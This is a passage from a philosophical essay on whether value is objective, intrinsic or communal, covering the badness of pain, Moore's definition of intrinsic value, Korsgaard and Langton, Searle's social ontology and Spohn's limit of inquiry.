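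We would expect this if pain has the two parts Hewitt describes. The patients still have the sensation but have lost the felt badness, so on her theory their pain is not bad in itself, though a burn they ignore may do them a lot of harm. But the cases fit equally well with the rival view that pain is bad because people dislike it, since these patients no longer seem to dislike it. Asymbolia is therefore a problem mainly for people who think the sensation of pain is bad whether or not it is unpleasant.

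Gerrans discusses another explanation of the condition, proposed by the philosopher Colin Klein, in which these patients feel detached from their pain, as if it were not their own. People with depersonalisation, who feel detached from themselves, sometimes say that a pain seems to be somebody else's. If Klein is right, the pain might still feel bad even though the patient is indifferent to it, and Hewitt would have to call it bad. Klein's proposal fits the patients' indifference to threats quite well, because a threat is not a painful sensation, so a loss of unpleasantness in pain would not explain that indifference. Gerrans tries to combine the two accounts by relating them to different levels of the brain's model of the self.

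The medical evidence is also thin. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) point out that Berthier's patients had recently had strokes, and that the damage often extended beyond the insula, the region thought responsible. The researchers knew of no replication of the finding. They tested a man called Roger, who had lost 90 per cent of his insula and nearly all of two other regions that researchers associate with the suffering in pain. He kept his hand in water at 0°C for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. His ratings reached the top of the scale in three of four trials. These results show that a person can suffer from pain without most of the brain tissue that was thought to make suffering possible, though they don't show that asymbolia is unreal.

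### Is pain bad because people dislike it?

Richard Hall argues that pain is unpleasant because people dislike it, and that the dislike is a separate mental state from the sensation. Christine Korsgaard holds a similar view, writing that "pain wouldn't hurt if you could just relax and enjoy it." She observes that lying down or taking a tranquilliser helps when one is in pain, although she thinks the sensations stay the same.

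Sharon Street, a critic of realism, asks what realists would say about someone who came to enjoy the sensation of pain. They could say that the sensation is still bad, which is hard to believe. Or they could say that it is no longer pain, because pain has to include a negative reaction, but then the badness of pain seems to depend on that reaction.

Hewitt replies that the reaction may itself be a feeling, which these arguments leave out. If it is, the reaction can be bad because of how it feels, without anyone having to dislike it. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, also denies that the rival view follows from the cases its supporters cite. Even if people could have the sensation of pain without disliking it, and it would then not be bad, the way pain usually feels might still explain both why people dislike it and why it is bad.

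Hewitt's reply has a drawback, because she is inclined to think that the unpleasantness of pain is a felt aversion. An aversion is an attitude, so on this account the badness of pain is independent only of any further attitude that the person or anyone else takes towards the feeling. This makes the two theories closer than they first appear.

The view that feelings are bad because we dislike them differs from Hewitt's when someone dislikes a feeling that is not unpleasant. A man who has given up drinking may accidentally swallow some whisky and wish that he did not feel its pleasant glow. If dislike were all that made feelings bad, the glow would be bad. Hewitt would say that it is good in itself, though perhaps dangerous, and her answer seems better. A defender of the rival view could say that disliking a feeling makes it bad only when the person dislikes how it feels, but he would then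 need to explain what the person dislikes about it, which Hewitt can do.

People also choose pain, for example as a penance or to prove that they are brave. *Conceptualizing suffering and pain* lists several such benefits and points out that they exist only because pain is unpleasant. In these cases the pain can be bad in itself and still worth having. Masochists are harder to explain because they seem to want the pain itself. Hewitt suggests that they feel pleasure, or relief from some psychological suffering, along with the badness. If a masochist felt no badness, her theory would imply that his experience was not intrinsically bad. Her theory can accommodate either case, but observers would find it difficult to tell them apart.

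### From one person's pain to everyone's reasons

Suppose Anna's toothache is bad because of how it feels. Her neighbour Ben could accept this and still ask why it gives him a reason to do anything, since he can't feel it. He might add, following David Hume, that no statement about how things are implies anything about how they ought to be. Hewitt agrees that this holds for neutral statements, but she thinks a full description of Anna's toothache isn't neutral, because what Anna feels is that this ought not to be happening.

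Hewitt thinks the feeling doesn't refer to any particular person or action. A baby can feel it before she has any idea of acting on it. Reasons to act arise only when we ask what would stop the pain, and they apply to anyone who can help. If Anna has a toothache, that may well be the dentist rather than Anna. Hewitt also thinks that people in pain feel that anyone who could help ought to, but she admits that others may examine their own pain and disagree. Although the feeling doesn't refer to a particular person, it doesn't refer to everybody either, so something outside it might still limit who has a reason to act.

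Her best argument is about what makes a future pain one's own. It relies on a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, who imagined surgeons replacing some of his cells with copies of Greta Garbo's. He would still be Parfit if they replaced only a few and would not be if they replaced them all, but there is no plausible point in between at which he would stop being himself. Parfit concluded that being the same person over time consists in physical and psychological connections, such as memory, which come in degrees.

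This is awkward for Ben if he thinks that only his own pains give him reasons. He could claim that a future pain stops being his concern at an exact number of cells, but he has no evidence for such a line. Or he could say that a future pain gives him less reason to act if he is less connected to the person who will feel it. Hewitt finds this as arbitrary as caring more about one's future pain if one will be wearing a shirt of the same colour. The comparison is not entirely fair, since most people think that memory and character matter more than shirts. But Ben already goes to the dentist to prevent pain that he doesn't feel now, so he can't dismiss Anna's toothache merely because he doesn't feel it. He could say that only present pain counts, but then he would have no reason to book his own check-up. Otherwise, he has to explain why memory and character make such a difference.

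Ben may still say that he doesn't care about Anna. Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what he already cares about, or would care about after sound deliberation. He suggested that people who claim otherwise might mean only that things would be better if the person acted. Hewitt says that this is what she means. Ben would then have a reason to help, even if nothing could persuade him to act on it. She also argues that everyone's good and bad experiences add up, and that we should seek the greatest balance of good over bad. But a person could accept that Anna's pain gives Ben a reason and still doubt that many mild headaches could add up to be worse than torture.

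### Knowing about felt value from outside

An experience that feels bad will still feel bad if the sufferer changes her opinion of it, but it may not if she stops feeling averse to it. A whole community could be wrong about whether an experience feels bad. If everyone in a village believed that calves feel nothing when branded, branding would hurt the calves just as much. Felt value could not exist without minds. Hewitt holds that it depends only on the experience itself, so she thinks even the torturer's pleasure is intrinsically good.

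She also thinks people know their own felt value directly, which might help protect the theory from the objection that evolution would have given us the same beliefs about value whether or not they were true. An agent that had never had a good or bad experience would have to learn about felt value some other way. Hewitt compares such an agent to a person blind from birth, to whom nobody can convey what colours look like. People born unable to feel pain are not in this position, because they know from other experiences what it is like to feel bad. Gerrans describes one who often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed an injury, but such people can still be distressed by pictures of wounds.

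The agent could learn from people's reports which experiences they find worse and roughly by how much, since the ratings Cabanac's subjects gave predicted their choices. But it would need to ask whether people mind a pain, not just whether it hurts, because a patient with asymbolia can truthfully say "That hurts" without suffering.

Behaviour is useful evidence of what someone feels, but it can mislead. The legs of people with severed spinal cords may withdraw from a harmful stimulus although the people report no pain. Hewitt also describes a patient who smiled and laughed while a researcher stimulated her brain, until one day she angrily told him that she was fed up and did not enjoy it at all. An actor can imitate pain perfectly, and a stoical person can hide it. But *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters* points out that behaviour can still be evidence of pain, just as a high fever is a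 sign of flu without logically implying it. Inference from the brain has limits too. An agent that relied on the regions Roger had lost would have wrongly predicted that he did not suffer.

With enough of this evidence, the agent could pass both tests for tracking. Its verdict would change when Anna's toothache eased, and it would stay the same if only the agent's own preferences changed. Kahane (2010), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new knowledge about value. If so, the agent could know that Anna's toothache was bad, and when it was getting worse, but it would not know what was so bad about it. The agent also could not ask whether an unfamiliar animal, such as a lobster, felt anything like what the agent had once felt. A person who has had toothache can ask this, but she too has to infer the answer from the lobster's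 body and behaviour.

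## Value that depends only on the thing itself

Philosophers call value intrinsic if it depends only on the thing that has it. Hewitt thinks the badness of a toothache is intrinsic in this sense. Later writers still start from the definition Moore gave in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (1922). Moore also claimed that people who insist that goodness is objective usually care instead that it is intrinsic.

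### If "better" meant "favoured by evolution"

Like Raibley, Moore called a view subjective if it makes goodness depend on people's attitudes. He then imagined someone who, in calling type A of human being "better" than type B, means only that evolution tends to make A more numerous and B less so. On this definition, betterness is as objective as anything can be, because even if everyone detested type A, it would still be better as long as evolution favored it in this way.

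Moore thought believers in objective goodness would dislike this definition as much as any subjective one, because both allow a thing's value to change when the thing itself hasn't. Suppose A outnumbers B in a cold climate because its members store more fat. If the climate warmed, B might do better and so become the better type, although no member of either type had changed. Similarly, if a good song is just a song that people like, as a subjective view might hold, the same song can be good in one decade and bad in the next.

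Moore noticed something similar among people who reject objective goodness as a superstition. They rarely mind the evolutionary definition, which requires nothing beyond biology. He concluded that they too were arguing about whether anything has a value that its circumstances cannot alter. He made an exception for right and wrong, which many people think are objective without thinking them intrinsic. He thought these people believe that right and wrong have a fixed relation to something intrinsically good.

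This diagnosis is only partly convincing. Suppose someone proposed that "better" means "taller". This would make betterness intrinsic, since a person's height belongs to the person, but no believer in objective goodness would accept it. They may likewise reject the evolutionary definition because multiplying faster has little to do with being good. Moore himself rejected the view that calling a state of mind good means that it is a state of pleasure, even though this view makes goodness intrinsic. So being intrinsic can be at most part of what believers in objective goodness want.

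### The definition and its two parts

In Moore's words, a kind of value is intrinsic if whether a thing has it, and how much, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". He meant two things by this:

1. One and the same thing cannot have the value in some circumstances and lack it in others, or have more of it in some than in others.
2. Anything exactly like the thing must have the value too, and to exactly the same degree.

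If a vase is intrinsically beautiful, it is as beautiful in a cellar as in a museum. A perfect copy would be equally beautiful, even if a forger made it yesterday and it sold for a very different price.

For Moore, two things differ in intrinsic nature when they are not exactly alike. Two vases don't differ in this way just because they are separate vases. A loud sound and a soft one may have the same quality and still differ in intrinsic nature, because they are not exactly alike.

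The first part of the definition causes trouble with things that change. If the vase cracks, it may lose its beauty, and Moore would apparently have to say that the cracked vase is not strictly the same thing. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value*, suspect that Moore's examples misled him. He liked to discuss patches of colour, and a yellow patch could hardly turn blue and still be the same patch. They allow a thing's intrinsic value to change when the thing itself changes, but not when only its surroundings do, which seems to keep everything Moore needed.

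### What "cannot" means

Moore found it much harder to say what he meant by "cannot" and "must". He meant more than that exactly similar things never do differ in value. If every beautiful thing happened to be one of a kind, no two exactly similar things would ever differ in beauty, because no beautiful thing would have an exact match. Even the property of pleasing Moore could meet this condition by luck.

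Value is not intrinsic either if it depends on the laws of nature as well as on the thing itself. Human noses might work in such a way that anything exactly like a certain rose would please everyone who smelled it. Pleasing people would then go with the nature of the rose, but only because of how noses happen to work. Moore therefore required that an exact copy of a thing with intrinsic value have the same value even in a universe with different causal laws. He compared this with colour, saying that anything exactly like a yellow patch would be yellow in any universe.

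Moore could not see how the "must" could be logical either, as it is when we say that a right-angled triangle must be a triangle. No law of logic seemed to him to imply that a copy of a beautiful thing would be beautiful, or that a copy of a yellow thing would be yellow. The yellow case seems easy to answer, because a copy of a different colour would not be an exact copy. This answer doesn't work for beauty, because Moore thought that a complete description of a thing would have to mention its colour but not its beauty. If two vases matched in every respect that the description covers, it would still be a further claim that they are equally beautiful.

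Moore held that goodness and beauty depend only on a thing's intrinsic properties without being intrinsic properties themselves. He knew of nothing else like this. He could say only that intrinsic properties seem to describe a thing in a way that values do not, and he admitted that he didn't know exactly what he meant by "must".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, almost all philosophers agree that a thing has whatever value it has because of its other features, which is part of what puzzled Moore. His claim is stronger because he required those features to belong to the thing itself. Hewitt avoids his difficulty by including badness among the qualities in a complete description of a toothache, but she then has to answer his open question argument.

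### Objective value that is not intrinsic

Moore claimed that any intrinsic kind of value must be objective, but that a kind of value can be objective without being intrinsic. The evolutionary example establishes the second half of this claim, and penicillin is a more ordinary example. It had the power to cure infections thousands of years before anybody knew it did. If it is good for people to recover, regardless of what anyone wants, then penicillin was valuable all that time, although nobody valued it. Yet this value was not intrinsic, because it depended on bacteria and human bodies, and penicillin would have been useless for this purpose in a world without infections.

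People miss this point partly because they use "intrinsic" in several ways. O'Neill (1992), in *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, found three senses in writing about the environment. The word can mean that a thing has value as an end and not merely as a means, it can have Moore's meaning, or it can mean that a thing has value independently of anyone's valuing it, which is one meaning of "objective".

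Mixing up these senses leads to bad arguments. Some critics of environmental ethics argue that forests can have intrinsic value only if there are objective values, and that since there are none, forests have no intrinsic value. O'Neill replies that someone who thinks all value comes from human attitudes can still value a forest as an end. Such a person can also want rainforests to survive after the last human being has died, just as she can want her great-grandchildren to grow up without poverty. Conversely, the philosopher W. D. Ross believed in objective value but thought that a universe without minds would contain nothing good in itself.

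Another argument is that rarity cannot contribute to the intrinsic value of a species, because whether a species is rare depends on how many other animals of that kind there are. That is correct in Moore's sense of "intrinsic", but it doesn't follow that a rare species is valuable only as a means to something else. O'Neill mentions John Muir, who opposed the damming of the Hetch Hetchy valley because he thought wild mountain parks should bear no marks of human work. The value Muir saw in the valley depended on a relation to human beings, namely their absence, but not on its usefulness to them.

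The last of O'Neill's senses has a weak and a strong reading. Suppose a beautiful flower is one that would delight an ideal observer in ideal conditions. A flower that nobody sees could then be beautiful, but we couldn't say what its beauty consists in without mentioning observers. O'Neill calls this objectivity in a weak sense. Attitude-independent value has to be objective in his strong sense, which requires that we can say what the value consists in without mentioning observers.

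### Korsgaard's two distinctions

In her paper "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983), Christine Korsgaard blamed much confusion on the habit of treating "intrinsic" and "instrumental" as opposites. Langton explains in *Objective and Unconditioned Value* that Korsgaard thought the terms belonged to different distinctions. One is between intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic value, which comes from some other source. The other is between valuing a thing as an end, for its own sake, and valuing it as a means to something else.

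Korsgaard argued that running these distinctions together distorts the question of objectivity. If whatever people value as an end has intrinsic value, a man who collects bottle tops for their own sake makes them intrinsically valuable, and goodness becomes too subjective. If instead, as Moore held, the things worth having as ends are those with intrinsic goodness, their goodness has nothing to do with what anyone cares about, which Korsgaard found mysterious. Once the distinctions are separated, a thing can be an end and still get its goodness from something else. On her reading of Kant, for example, people want happiness for its own sake, but it is good because a person of good will chooses it.

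Langton makes some amendments. People can value a thing for the sake of something else without valuing it as a means. For example, a man called Rudolph values his wedding ring because of its connection with his marriage, so he doesn't value it for its own sake. But he doesn't value it as a means either, since he isn't interested only in its effects. Langton also amends the account to say that things can have instrumental value, as well as be valued instrumentally, because penicillin had instrumental value before anyone valued it.

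Under the amended distinctions, how someone values a thing can differ from the value, if any, that the thing has. Money has instrumental value, but a miser values it for its own sake. A child may love a tattered teddy bear for its own sake even if the bear has no value at all. So the fact that someone treats a thing as an end does not show that it is good in itself.

### Can value be intrinsic and still subjective?

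Korsgaard proposed calling a thing objectively good if it is good unconditionally, or good on some condition that is met. Langton objects that this makes almost everything objectively good. If strawberry ice cream is good on condition that she likes it, and she does like it, then it is objectively good by this definition.

Langton prefers a test based on a question in Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. Do the gods love a thing because it is good, or is it good because they love it? She compares the first possibility to an umpire who calls "Out!" after watching the ball, and the second to a boss who shouts "Out!" when firing someone. The umpire is trying to report a fact, whereas the boss creates one. On this test, a value is objective only if valuing is like the umpire's call.

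She then uses Korsgaard's later work against Moore's claim that intrinsic value must be objective. Korsgaard came to think that human beings give value to themselves, as well as to the things they choose. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a thing has its value because someone values it, the value is subjective.
2. Suppose that a person has value because she values herself. Her value is then subjective.
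3. Value is intrinsic if it depends on nothing outside the thing that has it.
4. The person could value herself even if nothing else existed, so her value depends on nothing outside her.
5. Her value is therefore both intrinsic and subjective.

The fourth step is the most likely to arouse suspicion, because valuing is a relation and Moore wanted to exclude relations. But this relation is between a person and themselves. Langton compares it with being self-deceived or having three legs. Both involve relations, to oneself or among one's parts, but neither requires anything else to exist.

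Moore argued that no subjective property could be intrinsic, because whatever feeling he had towards a thing, an exact copy of it might exist in a universe where he did not exist and nobody had that feeling towards the copy. The argument works for a vase but fails for a woman who values herself, since an exact copy of her would presumably value herself too.

Moore could say that in a universe with different causal laws the copy might not value anything, because having an attitude is partly a disposition to behave in certain ways. But that reply would threaten his claim that being a state of pleasure is an intrinsic property, since pleasure may also involve such dispositions. A better reply is that he defined intrinsic *kinds* of value. If people confer one kind of value on themselves and on their frying pans, that kind is not intrinsic, because the value of the pan depends on people. Langton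 needs to count self-conferred value as a separate kind. That seems reasonable, but Korsgaard stressed how much the value of people has in common with the value of other things.

So the argument succeeds against Moore's general claim, but only for things that can have attitudes towards themselves. It doesn't show that anyone gets value this way, and Langton thinks nobody does. Her example is Maria von Herbert, who had studied Kant's work and wrote to him in 1791 after a love affair ended. In a later letter she described an emptiness inside her and all around her, and said that nothing attracted her. If people have value only because they value themselves, then Maria had none, and she was right to think so. Langton takes this as a reason to reject the theory. It also supports her suggestion that intrinsic value was not what Moore's objectivists wanted, since a value that Maria could lose by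 despairing would hardly satisfy them.

Hewitt's account of pain is a less strange example. If the unpleasantness of a pain is a felt aversion, as she was inclined to think, an exact copy of the experience would include the aversion and be just as bad. The badness would then be intrinsic to the experience but still depend on an attitude.

Rønnow-Rasmussen (2003), in *Subjectivism and Objectivism*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He separates the features for which a thing is valuable from whatever makes those features count. In chess, whether a rook may take a queen depends on where the pieces stand, but those positions matter because of the rules, which are not on the board. Similarly, a subjectivist can say that a vase is valuable because of its shape, and that the shape matters because people like it. O'Neill also thinks a subjectivist can say this, though he thinks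 Moore meant something that rules it out.

Someone who likes a shape for its own sake may like it wherever it occurs, even in a universe without people, so from her point of view an exact copy of the vase would have the same value in any universe. But an observer would add that if people had liked other shapes, the vase would have had no value. Rønnow-Rasmussen describes a version of the theory that avoids this, in which only the preferences people have in the actual world can give things value, wherever those things are. He admits that its plausibility may be hard to see. Without a restriction like this, the vase's value does not depend solely on the vase in the way Moore required, so Langton's argument is the stronger objection to him.

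### Things valuable for their own sake because of their relations

Something has final value if it is worth valuing for its own sake. Many philosophers have assumed that final value must be intrinsic, since valuing a thing for its own sake seems to mean valuing it for what it is like in itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen disagree. Their best-known example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Her admirers treasure it because she owned it, and they would not treasure an identical dress from the same shop.

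Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen deny that people treasure the dress only as a useful means of feeling close to Diana, though they grant that a wish to feel close to her may explain why people come to treasure it. They compare the dress with an untouched wilderness, which may seem valuable to people who could never visit it.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also reject the view that the value belongs to a fact, such as the fact that a dress of Diana's exists. On that view the value would be intrinsic after all, because her having owned the dress is part of the fact. They argue that it is good that the dress exists, if it is, only because the dress is valuable. They also ask which fact is supposed to have the value. An admirer may think that nobody should destroy the dress, yet not think that the world is better for having it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen believe that philosophers look for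 a fact because they assume that valuing something means preferring or promoting it. But people can also cherish a dress or protect a wilderness, and these are responses to things rather than to facts.

Langton doesn't share their intuition about the dress. She thinks people value it for Diana's sake, as Rudolph values his ring for the sake of his marriage. This description seems at least as natural, particularly since many admirers would lose interest in the dress if they stopped admiring Diana. The wilderness is a better example, because it is harder to say for whose sake people would value it.

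The distinction matters even if such examples remain doubtful. In a familiar argument for intrinsic value, we might say that medicine is good because it restores health, and that health is good because it lets people enjoy their lives, but such explanations have to end somewhere. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that this argument proves at most that something has value for its own sake, not that this value depends only on the thing's internal properties.

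In *Value Theory*, Hurka also discusses the view that pleasure is good only if the person who feels it is morally virtuous. On a strict definition like Moore's, the goodness of this pleasure is not intrinsic, because it depends on the person's character. On a looser definition, it is intrinsic as long as the goodness is located in the pleasure, whatever it depends on. Hurka says the choice of definition has no substantive implications, since people can express the same claims with either. Both definitions do let us deny that a torturer's pleasure is good. But if a writer uses "intrinsic" in the looser sense and an agent reads it in Moore's, the agent will wrongly think it may ignore who is feeling the pleasure.

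### How the two distinctions cross

Whether value is intrinsic is a separate question from whether it depends on attitudes, so there are four combinations. Each example in the table relies on a theory that someone could reject.

| | Depends on attitudes | Does not depend on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic** | A person's worth, if she has it because she values herself | The badness of a headache, if it is a felt quality and not an aversion |
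| **Extrinsic** | The value of Diana's dress, if it comes from people's admiration for her | The value of penicillin, if recovery is good whatever anyone wants |

Moore's evolutionary sense of "better", meaning better fitted to survive, is objective but not intrinsic, like the value of penicillin. If the feeling that makes a headache bad is an aversion, the headache's badness is subjective but still intrinsic to the experience.

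### Separating a thing from its circumstances

By definition, intrinsic value depends only on the thing itself, so it does not change when the attitudes of people who are merely judging the thing change. It may change when the attitudes are part of the thing, as when Maria stops valuing herself. A whole community could be wrong about a vase's intrinsic value, because the community's opinion is part of the vase's circumstances, not part of the vase. Moore's definition leaves open whether intrinsic value could exist without minds. Ross thought it could not, while O'Neill reports that Moore allowed that a world without humans could have some value, though very little.

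To judge this sort of value, an agent has to notice when it is responding to something other than the thing itself. To test an agent that judges the beauty of vases, someone could move a vase from a museum to a junk shop and change its label and price. If the verdict changes, the agent is responding to the circumstances. The tester could then replace the vase with a clumsier one in the same setting. If the verdict stays the same, the agent is probably not responding to the vase.

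No one can carry this out completely. A real copy is never perfect, so the agent may have to decide whether a slightly different glaze matters. Nobody can change the causal laws or observe the vase as it is when unobserved. For these cases the agent has to rely on thought experiments, such as the isolation test from Moore's earlier book *Principia Ethica*, in which the agent considers whether a thing would be good if it existed entirely alone. Even this test can mislead. Langton notes that rarity passes it, since a stamp that existed alone would be rare, but rarity depends on what else exists. It is safer to imagine the stamp both alone and among a million others like it, and ask whether its value would be the same.

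The agent also needs to know what it is judging. The absence of roads leading to a valley is a circumstance if the question is whether the valley is valuable in itself, but it is part of what the agent is judging if the question is about the fact that an untouched valley exists. An agent could make the same observations in both cases and still go wrong by answering the wrong question.

An agent might judge a vase the same way in a museum and a junk shop, and judge exact copies alike, yet know nothing about beauty. Suppose it calls every yellow vase beautiful and every other vase ugly. Its verdicts depend only on the vase itself, but on the wrong feature. On Moore's view, a complete description of the vase would not correct the mistake, because it would include the colour but need not include the beauty.

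## Value set by a community

A twenty-dollar bill is worth twenty dollars because people accept it as payment. The paper itself is worth almost nothing. A hermit who decides that his bill is worthless is mistaken, because shops would still accept it. But if everyone else came to agree with him, he would be right, even though the bill itself had not changed.

A value is communal if it depends on what a group accepts, or would accept under stated ideal conditions. Someone who calls morality objective in this sense means that one person can't make something right or wrong just by thinking so. The simpler theories are based on actual acceptance, and money is their best example.

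### How money can be a matter of fact

The philosopher John Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, asks how there can be money, marriages and governments in a world that consists of physical particles. He first distinguishes "observer-independent" things, such as gravity and the solar system, from "observer-relative" things, such as money and citizenship. A rough test of whether a fact is observer-independent is whether it could have held if there had never been any conscious beings. The earth would still have attracted the moon, but nothing would have been a twenty-dollar bill.

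The test is only rough because thoughts also need a conscious being, yet Searle doesn't count them as observer-relative. A woman who thinks her bill is money has that thought whether or not anybody else thinks she has it. So money depends on people's attitudes, but those attitudes don't depend on further attitudes towards them.

Searle also distinguishes statements that anyone can check, whatever their feelings, from matters of opinion. He calls the statement that Rembrandt was born in 1606 epistemically objective, but treats it as a matter of opinion whether Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens. Facts about money are observer-relative but also epistemically objective. For example, a bank clerk can count the money in a till accurately whatever they feel about capitalism.

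Searle uses a parable to explain how acceptance can replace physical structure. A community builds a wall around its houses, and the wall keeps people out because of its shape and size. Over the years it crumbles until only a line of stones remains. Anyone could step over the stones, but the line still keeps people out, solely because they accept that it has the status of a boundary. Searle's general formula is "X counts as Y in context C", and in this case the stones count as a boundary in that community.

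Duties and rights come with the status. If a field counts as Joan's, other people have a reason not to camp there even if they want to, which Searle calls a desire-independent reason. Such reasons can last while nobody is thinking about them. If Joan promises on Monday to help a neighbour on Friday, she still has the obligation on Tuesday night when they are both asleep.

People also don't have to accept each bill separately, because they accept general rules about which bills are money. A good forgery breaks those rules even if everyone who handled it took it to be genuine. A whole community can therefore be wrong about a particular bill, though it can't be wrong in the same way about whether such bills are money. Mäki (2021), in *Reflections on the Ontology of Money*, thinks that Searle's account does not explain money as an institution, because money depends on a larger institutional structure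 and not just on what people accept about it. If a country's courts and banks stopped working, for example, its bills might stop working as money, even if people still sincerely believed in them.

### The reformer's objection

Some customs, like money, depend on people accepting them. In a town where everyone eats with a fork, eating stew with one's hands is rude only because people there consider it rude. One of Searle's students said that the class nerd at his high school had a recognised obligation to help the others with their homework. That obligation existed only because the class recognised it. But we can still ask whether it was fair to the nerd, and it would be odd to answer that it was fair because the class thought so.

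Suppose that in a farming town of 1,000 adults, a dead man's land goes to his brother and his widow gets nothing. Clara says that this is wrong. If a practice is wrong exactly when more than half of the adults reject it, her claim is false by definition while only 499 others agree with her, and it becomes true when one more person does, although nothing has changed for the widows. None of those supporters could have joined her because she was right, since at the time she wasn't. And to find out whether the custom was wrong, people would have to count opinions, when the natural thing to do is to find out how widows live.

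Miller, in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, similarly objects that Searle's account weakens the ideas of a right and a duty, because it implies that human rights and the duties that go with them can exist only if people collectively accept them. People usually appeal to human rights when a government or a majority does not accept them. In a society that accepted slavery, Searle's account also seems to give everyone a reason to return an escaped slave, because he would count as somebody's property. Searle could say that stronger reasons outweigh this one, but if those reasons also depend on acceptance, that society may not have them.

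A defender of actual acceptance can argue fairly well that Clara is right, because the town may already accept that people should keep what they have worked for. If the widows worked the land as long as their husbands did, the custom violates the town's own principle, much as the forged bill violates the rules about currency. Many reformers argue this way. But Clara is then right only because her neighbours hold this principle, and she would still be wrong in a town that thought women's work didn't count.

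Someone can also agree with Searle that acceptance explains how a rule exists without thinking that acceptance makes the rule good. Clara needn't deny that the land belongs to the brother, which is an institutional fact that a lawyer could confirm. She claims that the town ought to change the rule.

Some of Searle's examples are like Langton's boss, who creates a fact by shouting "Out!" Accepting a bill as money, for instance, gives it a power it did not have before. Other examples are like Langton's umpire, who can make a wrong call. A driving examiner, for instance, may license someone who can't drive. Clara thinks that when her neighbours call their custom fair, they are doing something closer to licensing a driver than to issuing money. If acceptance alone makes a custom fair, they have nothing to find out before calling it fair.

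Acceptance also varies between groups. Searle describes the economist Hernando de Soto's observation about people in poor countries who hold land without title deeds. Their neighbours recognise the land as theirs, but they can't borrow against it because a bank requires official proof. Saying who recognises what is enough to explain this case. But if Clara's town accepts the custom and the rest of the country condemns it, telling her that it is right in the town and wrong in the country doesn't help her decide whether to oppose it.

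### Agreement at the limit of inquiry

Clara would be more likely to be right if value depended on what people would accept with more knowledge and better reasoning. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn develops this idea in *On the Objectivity of Facts, Beliefs, and Values* (2004), starting with agreement among actual people. He defines a group as sharing a statement, or accepting it intersubjectively, if every member who has a judgement on it accepts it. A statement is intersubjective in the group if the members share their acceptance of it, their rejection of it or their suspension of judgement, and subjective in the group otherwise.

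Spohn hopes all his readers agree that "Philosophy is fun", though he knows this is a minority opinion elsewhere. He counts "Philosophy is easy" as intersubjective because he thinks everyone who has considered it denies it. By this standard, if only two people in Clara's town have ever thought about inheritance and they agree, the town shares their view.

Agreement among people does not guarantee truth. Each person can be wrong, and Spohn sees no reason why a million people should differ in principle from one. Even people who collect all the evidence they can actually get, reason perfectly, discuss the question freely and reach the same verdict may still be misled by the evidence. For example, a murderer may have burned the only letter that could have convicted him and left the gardener's knife beside the body.

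Spohn therefore turns to the American philosopher Charles Peirce's idea of the limit of inquiry, the point at which people have acquired all possible experience and reasoned perfectly. Nobody could reach it, because we would have to inspect every place at every time, with much better memories than we have and without disturbing anything by looking at it. But the idea makes sense of facts that we will never discover. Spohn's example is whether, 25 billion days (about 68 million years) earlier, a dinosaur stood exactly where he was sitting. He counts this as an objective matter because everyone would agree about it at the limit. Beliefs held at the limit could not turn out to be false, because there would be no further evidence to show that they were.

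Some critics think the idea is empty because we can describe the ideal conditions only as those in which people believe the truth, which makes it trivial that beliefs held in those conditions are true. Spohn replies that we can establish some laws of rational belief, such as the rules of probability, without first knowing what is true. The same criticism is harder to answer about value. If ideal people are just people who value what is good, we learn nothing about goodness from what they would value. To avoid this, we would need rules for valuing well that don't already assume what is valuable, and people agree much less about those than about the rules of probability.

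Spohn thinks values might be objective in the sense that everyone would agree about them at the limit. Clara could then be right before anybody joined her, provided that everyone at the limit, including the brothers who gain the land, would reject the custom. Spohn does not expect values to be objective in the way mountains are, because he thinks nothing could be valuable in a world without valuers.

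Everyone at the limit has the same evidence and reasons equally well, which is enough to explain why they agree about the dinosaur. People with the same evidence may still value different things, and Spohn describes two features of values that make such differences likely.

### Why "I am without pain" is not a shared value

Spohn may accept the sentence "I am tired" at one in the morning while a rested colleague rejects it. They disagree only because the sentence leaves out who is tired and when. Once Spohn expands it to "Wolfgang is tired at January 6, 2002, 1 a.m.", everybody can accept it. Many subjective beliefs become objective when expanded this way.

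With values, spelling out a sentence in full can reveal that people agree less than they seem to. Everyone values what they express by "I am without pain", but each speaker is talking about a different person, so this isn't the universal agreement that would make a promising foundation for morality. Spohn's full version is "Wolfgang is without pain", which he values but his neighbours may not. He concludes that the values we get from our biology are highly subjective, and he thinks this lies at the root of all moral conflicts. For example, two patients who need the last dose of morphine are in conflict because each of them values being free of pain.

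This is easy to miss, because everyone, even Wolfgang's worst enemy, can accept as a fact about him that he values being free of pain. But accepting that he values something is different from valuing it oneself.

Spohn discusses the philosopher Christoph Fehige's attempt to close the gap. Fehige argues that empathy is a moral principle we can know without relying on experience, and that each of us should care about other people's pleasure and pain as much as they do. Equal concern matters because people who agree that something is bad may still disagree about what to do if they give it different weight. If Ben, from the earlier example, gives Anna's toothache a tenth of the weight she does, they may not agree that he should miss a concert to drive her to the dentist. Spohn finds it at least plausible that empathy is such a principle, but doubts that the argument as a whole succeeds.

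Spohn's point about pain concerns people as they are. It leaves open what they would value at the limit, where Ben would know exactly how Anna's toothache feels. That knowledge might make him care about it as much as she does, but it may not be enough on its own, since some torturers seem to know quite well how much they are hurting people.

### When valuing a life makes it satisfying

Most beliefs have no effect on whether they are true, but some do. Spohn mentions a medicine that helps only people who believe it helps. Those who trust it recover after taking it and those who distrust it stay ill, so experience supports what each person already thought. Their final beliefs depend on their first ones. In such cases inquiry has no single limit, and therefore there is no objectivity in Spohn's sense.

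Such beliefs are unusual, but Spohn thinks values normally behave this way. Someone who wants to be a philosopher can be happy as one, while the same life would be agony for someone who saw no value in it. A pregnant woman who wants a baby will probably find great satisfaction in having one, and a woman who doesn't may feel torn.

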